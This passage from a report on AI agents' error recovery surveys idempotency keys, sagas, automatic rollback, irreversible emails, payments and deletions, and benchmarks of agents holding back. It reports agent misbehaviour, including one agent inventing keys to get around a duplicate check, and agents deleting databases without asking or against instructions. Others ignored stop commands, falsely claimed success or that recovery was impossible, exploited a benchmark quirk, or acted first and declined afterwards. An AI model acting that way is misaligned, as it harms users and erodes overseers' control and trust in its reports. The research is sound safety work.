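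An agent that rewrites its code has more opportunities to lose the key. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 17 of their cases with gpt-oss-20b and gave it a tool that took a key with each action and returned the saved result for any key it had seen before. The agent did harm in 6 cases without the tool, in 5 with it, and in 7 when the software also blocked every change that bypassed the tool. With so few cases the differences mean little, but the tool failed because the agent gave each rewritten call a new key. In a further test, the researchers assigned the correct keys to the calls in the failed block. The tool reported a conflict three times, and each time the agent got around it by inventing a new key.

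Rolling back an agent's memory creates the same problem, because the agent no longer has the key. In an experiment reported in *ACRFence*, an agent made a bank transfer with a random reference number, which the simulated bank used to detect duplicates. After the software restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent repeated it with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a separate payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, but a restore would also erase a stronger model's memory of the transfer. Users of several common agent frameworks have reported repeated charges and e-mails after a resume or retry. *ACRFence* also found that a restore can bring back one-time approvals that the agent has already used, so services should keep their own records of used approvals.

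It is better for software outside the agent to assign the key and keep it through rewrites and rollbacks. One option is to calculate the key from the content of the call, so that identical calls get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against their 30 harmful recoveries. Depending on how strictly they compared the calls, it would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of them. But in 30 runs it would also have caught calls that the task needed. For example, an agent has to add the same product again after it clears a cart and the application rejects an order. In the shop, a customer who is owed 2 euros on each of two lamps would get only one refund.

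*ACRFence* proposes having a language model compare the recipient and amount in a new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers, but it doesn't test this. For refunds, a simpler solution is to build the key from the shop's own records, such as the order number and the product line. Someone then has to decide in advance what makes two refunds the same, because the software can't infer that from the calls.

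Even a perfect idempotency key only prevents repeats. It wouldn't have stopped any of the six wrong changes in Trofimov and Novikov's sample, because none of them repeated an earlier order. It also doesn't help when an operation is half finished and can't be completed.

### Sagas

The usual way to back out of a half-finished operation is the saga, mentioned earlier, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. Each step $T_i$ takes effect at once and has a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything before it, in reverse:

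$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_{j-1},\ C_{j-1},\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. In the shop, the payment refers to the credit note, and the accounting program may block the cancellation of a credit note while a payment is attached to it. The agent therefore has to deal with the payment first.

The sequence contains no $C_j$ because the saga relies on the failed step having done nothing. That is a safe assumption about a database transaction but not about a request that timed out. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel, and the request for a rental car times out. If it cancels the flight and the hotel but the car booking went through, the traveler is left with only a car. Wrongly assuming that a step succeeded is just as bad, because the agent might then ask a customer to pay back a refund that never went out. An agent has to find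 out what happened to the uncertain step before it compensates for anything.

Undoing everything may also cost more than completing the task. Suppose cancelling the flight costs 50 euros and the hotel 20, while another company has a similar car for 15 euros more. Completing the trip would cost an extra 15 euros, while undoing it would cost 70 and leave the traveler without a trip. Like other compensating actions, cancelling also leaves side effects, such as a seat that has since gone to somebody else. The agent can compare the prices, but the traveler may have good reasons for not wanting the other company, so the agent should ask unless the traveler has set a budget for changes.

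### Two ways to automate compensation

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together. The system pairs each operation with a compensating one and records the data, each operation and the reason for it, and the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system can use these dependencies to cancel only the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense.

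A language model does much of this work, including writing the program that carries out the plan. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, consider that too unreliable and leave recovery to an ordinary program that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs a compensating action for each call, starting with those that depended on others. It then records what it did in the agent's memory, so that the agent continues with a correct picture of its surroundings.

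The program also has to identify which tool undoes which. It checks the developer's settings first, then the tool's own description, where a developer can write that `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`. If it finds nothing in either place, it queries a model.

Perera and colleagues tested both systems and two plain agents on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times per task.

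| Task | Plain agent | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last task is a textbook saga in which the agent only has to cancel two flights. RAC still failed once, and when the researchers repeated the task with the stronger GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every time. They suspect hallucination, though three runs are too few to be sure. In one test without a spending limit, SagaLLM replanned ten times and used 5 million tokens before giving up on the permanently failed machines. Its results may understate how well it works, because its published code didn't run and Perera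 and colleagues had to repair it.

When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is a dangerous default. An e-mail tool has no compensating tool, so after a failure RAC could skip the e-mails the agent had sent and report a complete rollback. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is much safer here. After an error that looks temporary, RAC's published algorithm also retries without checking whether the failed call took effect, so it would need idempotency keys to be safe for payments.

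### Reverting a repair that makes things worse

A saga starts its compensating actions when a step fails, but a repair can also run without error and leave things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a system of agents that fixes breakdowns in cloud services, which are programs that run across many machines. The system treats each repair as a small transaction.

1. The software makes sure that only one agent can change the service, and records the present state.
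2. The repair agent runs at most 20 commands. The software refuses any command it couldn't undo, or substitutes a safer one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
3. The software measures how severe the problem is now.
4. If the severity is no higher than before the repair, the changes stay. Otherwise the software reverses them one by one, starting with the latest.

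The severity of a state $s$ is a weighted sum,

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|$$

where $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service guarantees and $L$ the set of machines that have stopped working properly. The measure applies to the end of a repair, not to each command, because a good repair often makes things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a machine out of service and the severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9, so the repair stays. In another, a faulty update takes it from 15 to 24 to 30, and the software goes back to 15. If every undo is exact, the severity after each attempt can never be higher than at the start.

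The researchers compared this with simpler methods on 13 simulated breakdowns, using GPT-4o.

| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| More attempts, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| More attempts, each after undoing the last one | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

The system allowed nine retries. If each of the ten attempts had an independent 2-in-13 chance of success, about 81% of the problems would be solved, so the 69.2% solve rate is roughly what repeated fresh starts should produce. Without the undo, spending more time on retries solved only one more problem, apparently because each failed attempt made the next one harder.

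On another set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the benchmark that let it remove the fault by restarting the failed programs. A real fault would often come back. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models should solve more problems at the first attempt, leaving less for the undo to add.

Chen and colleagues concede that an exact undo is hard to guarantee when outside systems are involved. They also treat the states in the middle of a repair as hidden in their proof. Other agents can't see those states, but customers would notice an outage while the severity was at 30, even if the software later returned it to 15.

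For the shop, the bigger limitation is the measure of severity. Wrong prices don't trigger alerts or overload machines, so if a repair changed every price to one cent, $\mu$ would stay at zero and the software would keep the change. The shop would need a different measure, such as the number of prices that differ from the owner's list.

### Whether agents write undo procedures that work

STRATUS records changes mechanically, but many tools have no ready-made undo, so somebody has to write one. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write an undo when it modifies an agent's own set-up, such as its settings, tools and the files it uses. For each of 600 tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote a change, a procedure for saving whatever an undo would need, and the undo itself.

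An undo that works from one starting state may fail from another, so Sah and colleagues tested every undo from dozens of starting states, most of which the model hadn't seen.

Of the 600 changes, 478 achieved their purpose. The undo worked for 281 of those and was defective for the other 197 (41%). When the researchers told the model the kind of defect and let it retry up to four times, it fixed none of the 197.

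That 41% exaggerates how badly the model reasoned, because the model could write its undo procedures only in a small set of commands, which couldn't restore files or the order in which programs run. A search program with full information found a working undo in those commands for only 48 of the 197 changes. So a working undo was possible for at least 329 of the useful changes, and the model got 48 of those wrong, about 15%. When more commands were available, the search program found an undo for 191 of the 197, and the model wrote a working one for 142 of the 143 that the new commands had made possible.

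The model fixed 38 of the 48 cases where the original commands were enough, once it received a report of exactly which settings hadn't returned to their old values. An operator who wants agents to write undo procedures should probably supply commands that cover everything the agent can change, test each procedure from several starting states and tell the agent exactly what wasn't restored. This is feasible for settings and files but much harder for a payment service, where nobody can try a refund and its reversal from dozens of starting states unless the service offers a test version.

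### What a safe repair needs

In the refund example, the agent should check which of the credit note, the payment and the e-mail took effect before it writes any code. It will find that only the e-mail is missing and needs to send only that. If the payment request timed out, it can send the request again with the original key. If there was no key but the service publishes a maximum delay, it can wait that long and then check whether the payment went through. Otherwise it should escalate and include the time, amount and reference of the uncertain payment, so that the owner can ask the payment company.

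Trofimov and Novikov warn that the traces of a failed block are evidence of what the agent did, not permission to change those things again. Agents in their sample emptied carts and created records that had nothing to do with the failure. An operator can give a repair narrower rights than the original task had. For this refund, the agent might be allowed to pay at most 2 euros, only on order 5120, and to delete nothing. STRATUS's limit of 20 commands has a similar purpose, but for a payment the amount and the recipient matter more than the number of commands.

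Comparing the result with the task can catch harm that a search for repeated calls misses. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that flags an agent for calling the same function again after a failure. Its flags were right 91% of the time and it found 75% of the duplications, but it found only 41% of all the harm, because a deletion or a wrong order can happen without a repeated call. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the comparison. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain.

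As with a dry run, a program can make the comparison if somebody has written down the expected result. For this refund, the result should be one credit note, one payment of 2 euros and one e-mail for order 5120, with no other changes to the accounts. If the program finds two payments, the agent should stop and escalate, since the only compensating action left is to ask the customer to return the extra money.

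## Sent messages, payments and deletions without backups

An agent can repair a mistake quietly only if it can do the whole repair itself and leaves nobody outside with evidence of the mistake. Sent messages, completed payments and deletions without backups don't qualify, because each fails one of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration. An outsider has received the message, the money is in an account the agent doesn't control, and no copy of the deleted record remains to restore. Sent messages and deletions without backups therefore belong to R4, the irreversible class, as do some payments.

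### Why nobody can unsend an e-mail

When the shop's software sends an e-mail, the shop's mail server sends a copy to the customer's mail server. Deleting the e-mail from the shop's "sent" folder removes only the shop's copy. The agent can't log in to the customer's mailbox to delete the other copy, and a customer who has read the e-mail may remember the price even if every copy is deleted.

The "undo send" button in mail programs works by delaying the e-mail. Gmail holds each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and the button cancels the sending during that time. The ten-minute hold suggested earlier for the shop works the same way. An agent that sends mail through a programming interface usually gets no such delay.

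Some services can remove a message after delivery. Microsoft Exchange can delete an e-mail from a colleague's mailbox, because the same organization runs both mailboxes, but not from a customer's. WhatsApp lets a sender delete a recent message for everyone in a chat, but recipients see a notice that it was deleted.

The remaining option is to send a correction, which also discloses information. Customers who never opened the e-mail with the wrong price will learn from the correction that the shop made a mistake. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, the correction confirms that the address is real and that the shop didn't mean to share it. A correction can also contain a new mistake. If the agent puts all the recipients in the visible address line, each of them gets everybody else's address. The agent should therefore write the correction and let the owner decide whether to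 send it.

A silent repair could also keep the owner from meeting legal duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that discloses personal data by mistake normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to tell the data protection authority, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The owner may also hear of the mistake from the recipients. Wang and colleagues describe a woman in Portland whose Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The couple found out when the employee told them.

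### An e-mail system that could rewind itself

A mail system can undo mistakes made within it. In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Brown and Patterson describe one they built to let administrators recover from errors such as a badly configured spam filter.

1. During normal use, a program between the users and the mail server logs every request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one". It logs what the user asked for and not what the server did, since the server may be doing the wrong thing.
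2. After a mistake, the administrator rewinds the whole system to a snapshot from before it.
3. The administrator repairs the cause, for example by correcting the filter.
4. The software replays the logged requests on the repaired system, so that mail which arrived since the snapshot isn't lost.

Unlike an ordinary restore, a replay keeps later changes, but it can contradict what people have already seen. Suppose a faulty filter let a message through on Monday and the recipient read it. When the software replays Monday with the corrected filter, the message disappears.

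To find such cases, the software keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores differences that nobody saw, because changing those results was the purpose of the repair. If a user did see the old version, the software puts a message in their mailbox apologizing and explaining what changed and why. It also looks for decisions that users may have based on the old version. If someone deleted a message after reading text that the replay has changed, the software cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide whether to delete the message.

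Rejected mail needed a different solution. If a misconfigured server refuses a message and notifies the sender, the sender may phone instead or write to somebody else. Delivering the message during a later replay could then cause confusion, so the system does not deliver it. It delays the final rejection, typically for four hours, to give the administrator time to fix the problem. Meanwhile, it notifies the sender that delivery has failed for now and that it will keep trying.

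Brown and Patterson thought users would accept these changes if someone explained them, and pointed to virus filters that already replaced suspicious messages with an explanatory note. Their tests measured speed and storage with up to 10,000 simulated users, so they don't show how real people would react. The system covers only incoming mail and the users' own mailboxes, and they left "unsending e-mail on the Internet" to other researchers.

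If the shop logs which customers viewed or received which price, the agent can restore the prices that nobody saw and give the owner a list of the customers who need an explanation. Without that log, the owner has to either write to every customer or leave the affected ones without an explanation.

### Who can reverse a payment

Payment methods differ a great deal in who can reverse a payment, how long they have and who bears the cost.

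| Payment | Who can reverse it | How long they have | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment that the shop has authorized but not collected | The shop | Until it collects the money, usually within days | Nobody, or nearly so |
| Collected card payment, by refund | The shop | Usually months | The shop, which often doesn't get the processing fee back |
| Collected card payment, by chargeback | The customer's bank, if the customer disputes the payment | Commonly up to 120 days | The shop, plus a fee, unless it wins the dispute |
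| US wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | No fixed period, but the recipient may spend the money | The sender |
| Euro instant transfer | The recipient's bank, which may need the recipient's consent | Ten banking days for recalling a duplicate | Often the sender |
| Stablecoin transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | No right to a recall | The sender |

A *chargeback* is a forced reversal of a card payment. It protects customers by returning their money, so it doesn't help a shop recover refunds that its agent paid by mistake. An agent with access to saved card details might try to recover the refunds by charging the customers' cards. The customers never agreed to those charges, so they could dispute them, and the shop would lose the money again and probably pay a fee for each dispute.

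Leaving a mistake uncorrected may be the sensible choice. If the agent has paid 50 wrong refunds of 2 euros each, the shop is 100 euros short, and asking 50 customers to send back 2 euros could easily cost more than that in staff time and goodwill. The money and customers are the owner's, so the agent should list the wrong refunds and let the owner decide.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers. After the recipient's bank has accepted a transfer, the sender normally needs that bank's agreement to cancel it, and can do so only for certain errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or too large an amount. The sender may also have to cover the bank's losses and legal fees. Consumers who send money abroad have a right to cancel within 30 minutes of paying if the recipient hasn't received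 the money yet. A shop paying a supplier doesn't have this right.

EU law requires instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, which leaves no time to notice a mistake. Banks in the euro area must therefore check before the transfer whether the recipient's name matches the account number. This check, a kind of dry run, catches a wrong account number but not a wrong amount or a refund the customer wasn't owed. If the payer enters the wrong account number, the payer's bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money and may charge for doing so.

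A *stablecoin* is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A shared network of computers records each transfer, and no bank can recall a transfer once the network has confirmed it. Some issuers can freeze the tokens at a given address, and the GENIUS Act, a US law from 2025, requires issuers to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. Freezing tokens stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't return them to the sender, and an issuer is unlikely to freeze tokens over a mistaken refund.

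A delay before payment protects the money only if someone is watching the queue. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to queue transfers. Nobody noticed them until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. Ether transfers are as final as stablecoin transfers.

Even an easy refund leaves a trace with the other party. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A refund would still have left a charge and a credit on his card statement, and the shop would have had to handle the return of an order it had filled correctly. A chargeback would have moved the cost to the blameless shop. Rolling back the agent would have made matters worse if it had then ordered the eggs again, as the restored agent in *ACRFence* repeated a bank transfer.

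### What survives a deletion

Whether anyone can reverse a deletion depends on what copies remain, and several kinds of safeguard can leave one.

A *recycle bin* keeps deleted files in a folder from which anyone with access can restore them. Many commands that agents use, including Unix `rm`, bypass it. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

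Online services can make deletions reversible through *soft deletion*. The service marks the data as deleted and hides it, and a separate program erases it when a deadline passes. Until then, removing the mark restores the data exactly. This works only if the agent's command goes through the part of the service that handles soft deletion, and not every command does.

A *backup* is a separate copy, and it is *independent* if the command or account that destroyed the original can't also destroy the copy. The service usually keeps it for a limited time, the *retention period*. *Backups*, a documentation page from the hosting company Railway, lists three schedules. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two. The newest backup made before a mistake may already be nearly one interval old, so it is certain to remain available only for the retention period minus one interval.

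| Schedule | How long Railway keeps each backup | Most work a restore can lose from before the mistake | Time in which someone can certainly still find a good copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 7 days | 20 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 30 days | 59 days |

If the shop kept only daily backups, an owner who found a wrong price after a week would have no good copy to restore. All three schedules together would cover nearly two months, but for a mistake found that late, the copy could be missing up to a month of good work.

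| What is left after the deletion | What someone can get back | Can the agent repair it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A recycle bin or a soft-deleted copy | Everything, until the deadline | Often |
| Only an independent backup | The state at the last backup | Usually not, because the agent shouldn't control that backup |
| No copy, but the disk hasn't reused the space | Perhaps some of the files | No, this takes special tools and often a specialist |
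| Nothing on the owner's systems | Whatever other people's records contain | No |

The third row exists because deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index. The contents stay until something overwrites them or the disk clears the space itself, as modern solid-state disks often do soon afterwards. In the last row, the shop could rebuild many of its old prices from order confirmations and the payment company's records, which would be compensation rather than restoration.

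### PocketOS

The most widely reported case of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which row applies. According to the AI Incident Database, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April. PocketOS founder Jer Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that car-rental companies use the software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some can't operate without it.

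The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6 (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found that a password or key didn't match. By Crane's account, it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from Railway. Deleting the volume, which held the live data, took about nine seconds and seemed to delete its backups too.

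The agent thus made the deletion without asking, to try to fix a problem that had done no damage. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked, which is consistent with what it did.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the company's set-up process had made the broad token the easiest choice. The agent then sent the command to delete the volume straight to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately. A person deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

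Crane put much of the blame on Railway for accepting a delete command without confirmation, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions. Both had a business to defend, but their accounts are consistent. The deletion happened because the agent guessed, its token had too many permissions, and the command took effect immediately.

PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires, hardware failures and similar events, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab says that the delete command only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, and that PocketOS recovered all its data. Crane, who had at first reported losing three months of reservations, confirmed the recovery. Leib reports that Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.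 PocketOS's customers had been having trouble for more than a day by then, so most of the delay came before the two were in contact.

An agent shouldn't count on such a rescue. Eleven days earlier, in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer had asked for help after the same command deleted a volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the website. A disaster backup might have helped this customer too, but the employee didn't offer one. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database asked for the same check that PocketOS got. The answer was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

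Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, and Abdelwahab writes that it now also delays the deletion of backups. These delays would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo, but they wouldn't help the shop, whose agent changes rows inside a database that keeps running.

### Two later cases

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, repeated a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4 denies this. According to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4's investigation attributed the loss to human error and found no AI involvement.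 The case therefore shouldn't count as an agent's mistake unless better evidence appears. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but this delayed the launch until 2027.

The other case rests on one person's account. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, which copies files between a user's devices and its servers. Such services also copy deletions, so they work as backups only because they keep deleted files for a while, typically 30 days on a personal plan. If Baude hadn't opened the folder until the next term, the notes might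 have been unrecoverable.

### Incidents with no effective repair

Wang and colleagues reviewed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI harm and found 42 (6%) in which the people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get any meaningful remedy. In 22 of the 42, a person was involved at each step of the system's work, and most of what needed repair was text the system had written. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the text, but similar claims reappeared after three days.

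In the other 20 incidents, the system had acted more or less by itself, and Wang and colleagues describe two types of failure among them. In one, the agent destroys the means of recovery, as Antigravity did when it bypassed the recycle bin. In the other, its action affects someone outside the interaction. Their example is the agent mentioned at the start, which removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. An independent backup protects against the first type, but no backup of the user's data can restore the stranger's place. Only the booking service could do that, and it might have to move somebody else down the list.

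The 42 cases don't show how often agents cause irreparable harm. The databases contain what journalists and users chose to report, which favours dramatic losses, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates. Early reports can also make a loss look more final than it was. In discussing reversal, they cite the PocketOS deletion as a case where the agent deleted the backups along with the database, but Railway restored the data.

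Another of their categories covers 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of them, the system was acting with little human involvement. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and press a button in the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. For actions this fast, the delay has to be built into the service that carries them out.

### What the agent can still do

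An agent that can't undo its mistake can still keep it from getting worse and help a person use whatever time is left.

An agent that is making a mistake it can't undo should stop, but someone may have to force it to. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting emails from the inbox of a director at Meta who works on AI alignment. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. An operator should therefore be able to cut off an agent's access without relying on the agent to obey a message. In the shop, this could be a switch that blocks the agent's account at the payment company.

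To contain the damage, the agent can next halt the shop's refunds and outgoing mail and ask the payment company whether it can stop refunds already in progress. It shouldn't ask customers for money back on its own, because that message can't be unsent either.

After a deletion, an agent often helps most by leaving the system alone. Rebuilding the project, downloading files again or writing a recovery script to the same disk may overwrite the deleted data. The agent also shouldn't empty recycle bins to free space or delete the project to start over, because this may delete the backups too.

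Restoring a backup can delete other backups. Railway's documentation for its database service warns that a restore removes any backups newer than the one restored. Suppose the shop's agent discovers on Friday that it damaged the price table, assumes this happened on Wednesday, and restores Tuesday's backup. The restore removes Wednesday's and Thursday's backups. If the damage happened on Friday morning, the agent needed Thursday's backup. Railway does keep the volume that was in use before the restore, and it holds the change until someone has reviewed it, but that review doesn't protect the data if the agent approves its own change.

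Reporting quickly matters more here than for mistakes that the agent can undo, because the remaining remedies expire. The sender of an international payment may have 30 minutes, a deleted Railway volume lasts 48 hours, and the newest good daily backup may last only 5 days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner has a 60% chance of recovering a misdirected payment if the agent reports it at once, and only 20% if the agent first spends 20 minutes on a repair of its own that fails. If the agent's repair succeeds with probability $q$, trying it first is better only if

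$$q + (1-q) \times 0.2 > 0.6$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 50%. An agent that can't reach the recipient's account has almost no chance of success, so it should report first. It can go on containing the damage while it waits for an answer. A report that reaches an empty office on Friday evening doesn't help much, so the operator should arrange in advance whom the agent can reach outside working hours.

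The report should include the details the bank or hosting company will ask for. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer gave the deleted volume's identifier and the approximate time of the deletion. The agent has such details in its log for both deletions and payments, and can write them down within seconds, along with the steps it has taken since the mistake.

The agent should be more careful about saying whether the loss is permanent. PocketOS's backups looked deleted but weren't, and in 2025 an agent made by Replit told a user that a rollback wouldn't work, but the user then recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). If the agent reports "I deleted the volume at 20:40 and I can't see any backups", the owner will know to phone the hosting company, but an owner who is told "The data is gone" may not bother.

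## How well agents judge what can be undone

An agent with a good snapshot can still choose badly if it is wrong about what the snapshot covers. It may take an irreversible action without asking because it believes it can undo it, or abandon recoverable data because it believes the loss is final. The Antigravity agent that marked `git checkout` as safe to run without approval overestimated what it could undo.

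An agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications, made the opposite mistake in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It then told him that Replit's rollback function wouldn't work in this case, but Lemkin recovered the data and posted that the rollback had worked.

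Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. If so, it described the recovery options without having looked them up, and even a more careful owner might have believed it because it sounded as if it knew. A simple remedy is a read-only tool that lists the existing snapshots with their times, so the agent can report what is on the list. Masad also announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, which protects the live data even when the agent misjudges what can be undone.

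It is hard to say how often agents make either mistake, because there seems to be no published test in which agents judge whether an action can be undone and the answer is then checked by trying to undo it. There are hints that models overlook details. In the review of Waghmare and Sufi's registry, one suggested rating put a browser's search tool in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, even though the tool has an option that names an output file. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls are irreversible came from Claude's own classification, so any similar oversights by Claude would affect it.

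### Acting first and declining afterwards

The closest thing to a test of this judgment measures whether agents hold back when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should do one of them, but in the other the detail makes the work wrong or unsafe, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. Some of these details are visible from the start, such as a missing parameter or contradictory instructions. Others appear only as the agent works, such as a tool that fails or two records that disagree.

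An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the work correctly in the version that calls for it and holds back in the other, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. A program checks whether the agent made the critical change, and a language model judges whether its final reply declined or asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models did the work correctly in 80.6% of the versions that called for it and held back in 59.1% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

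The table shows what the agents did in the versions of the tasks where they should have held back. About half the tasks asked only for a report, and on those only the reply counts.

| What the agent did | What its final reply conveyed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | It declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back | It neither declined nor asked | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | The work was done | 19.7% |
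| Went ahead | It had declined | 2.6% |

The last row, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, is the worst for anyone who wants to repair the damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A customer who reads that the agent couldn't make the new booking may not realize that the old one is gone, and so may not phone the airline while it might still help.

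There were 115 such runs, 98 of them on tasks that asked for a change, or about 4% of the runs on those tasks. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models also made $500 transfers after noting that the tool for verifying the transfer was missing. Three models tried to send $5,000,000 and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

The agent's main mistake in the flight case was the order of its steps. Reading the instructions and checking for seats changes nothing, so an agent can do both before it cancels anything. An agent that treats cancelling and rebooking as two separate, harmless-looking steps misses that the customer can't go back once the flight is cancelled. More information wouldn't always have helped. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop turned up during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's reply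 and went ahead anyway.

Judged by their replies, agents also refused about as often when a task would change something (63.0%) as when it only asked for information (62.0%). Refusing was right in all of these runs, so a careful agent would have refused closer to 100% of the tasks that change something. However, Liu and colleagues didn't separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, and an agent that was bold with reversible changes and cautious with irreversible ones could produce the same average.

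Software generated all the environments and tasks, but three people who each checked a sample of 100 pairs rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task once. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Newer models may do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

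### What training has changed

The longest series of figures on one narrow version of this problem, agents that destroy a user's edits, comes from OpenAI's *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's Codex programming models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they found edits a user had made during the task. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with extra instructions in the Codex program that tell the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

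Later models also learned to undo their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training in which agents had to revert their own changes after long sessions while leaving a simulated user's work alone. The table gives their scores, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns come from difficult long sessions reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

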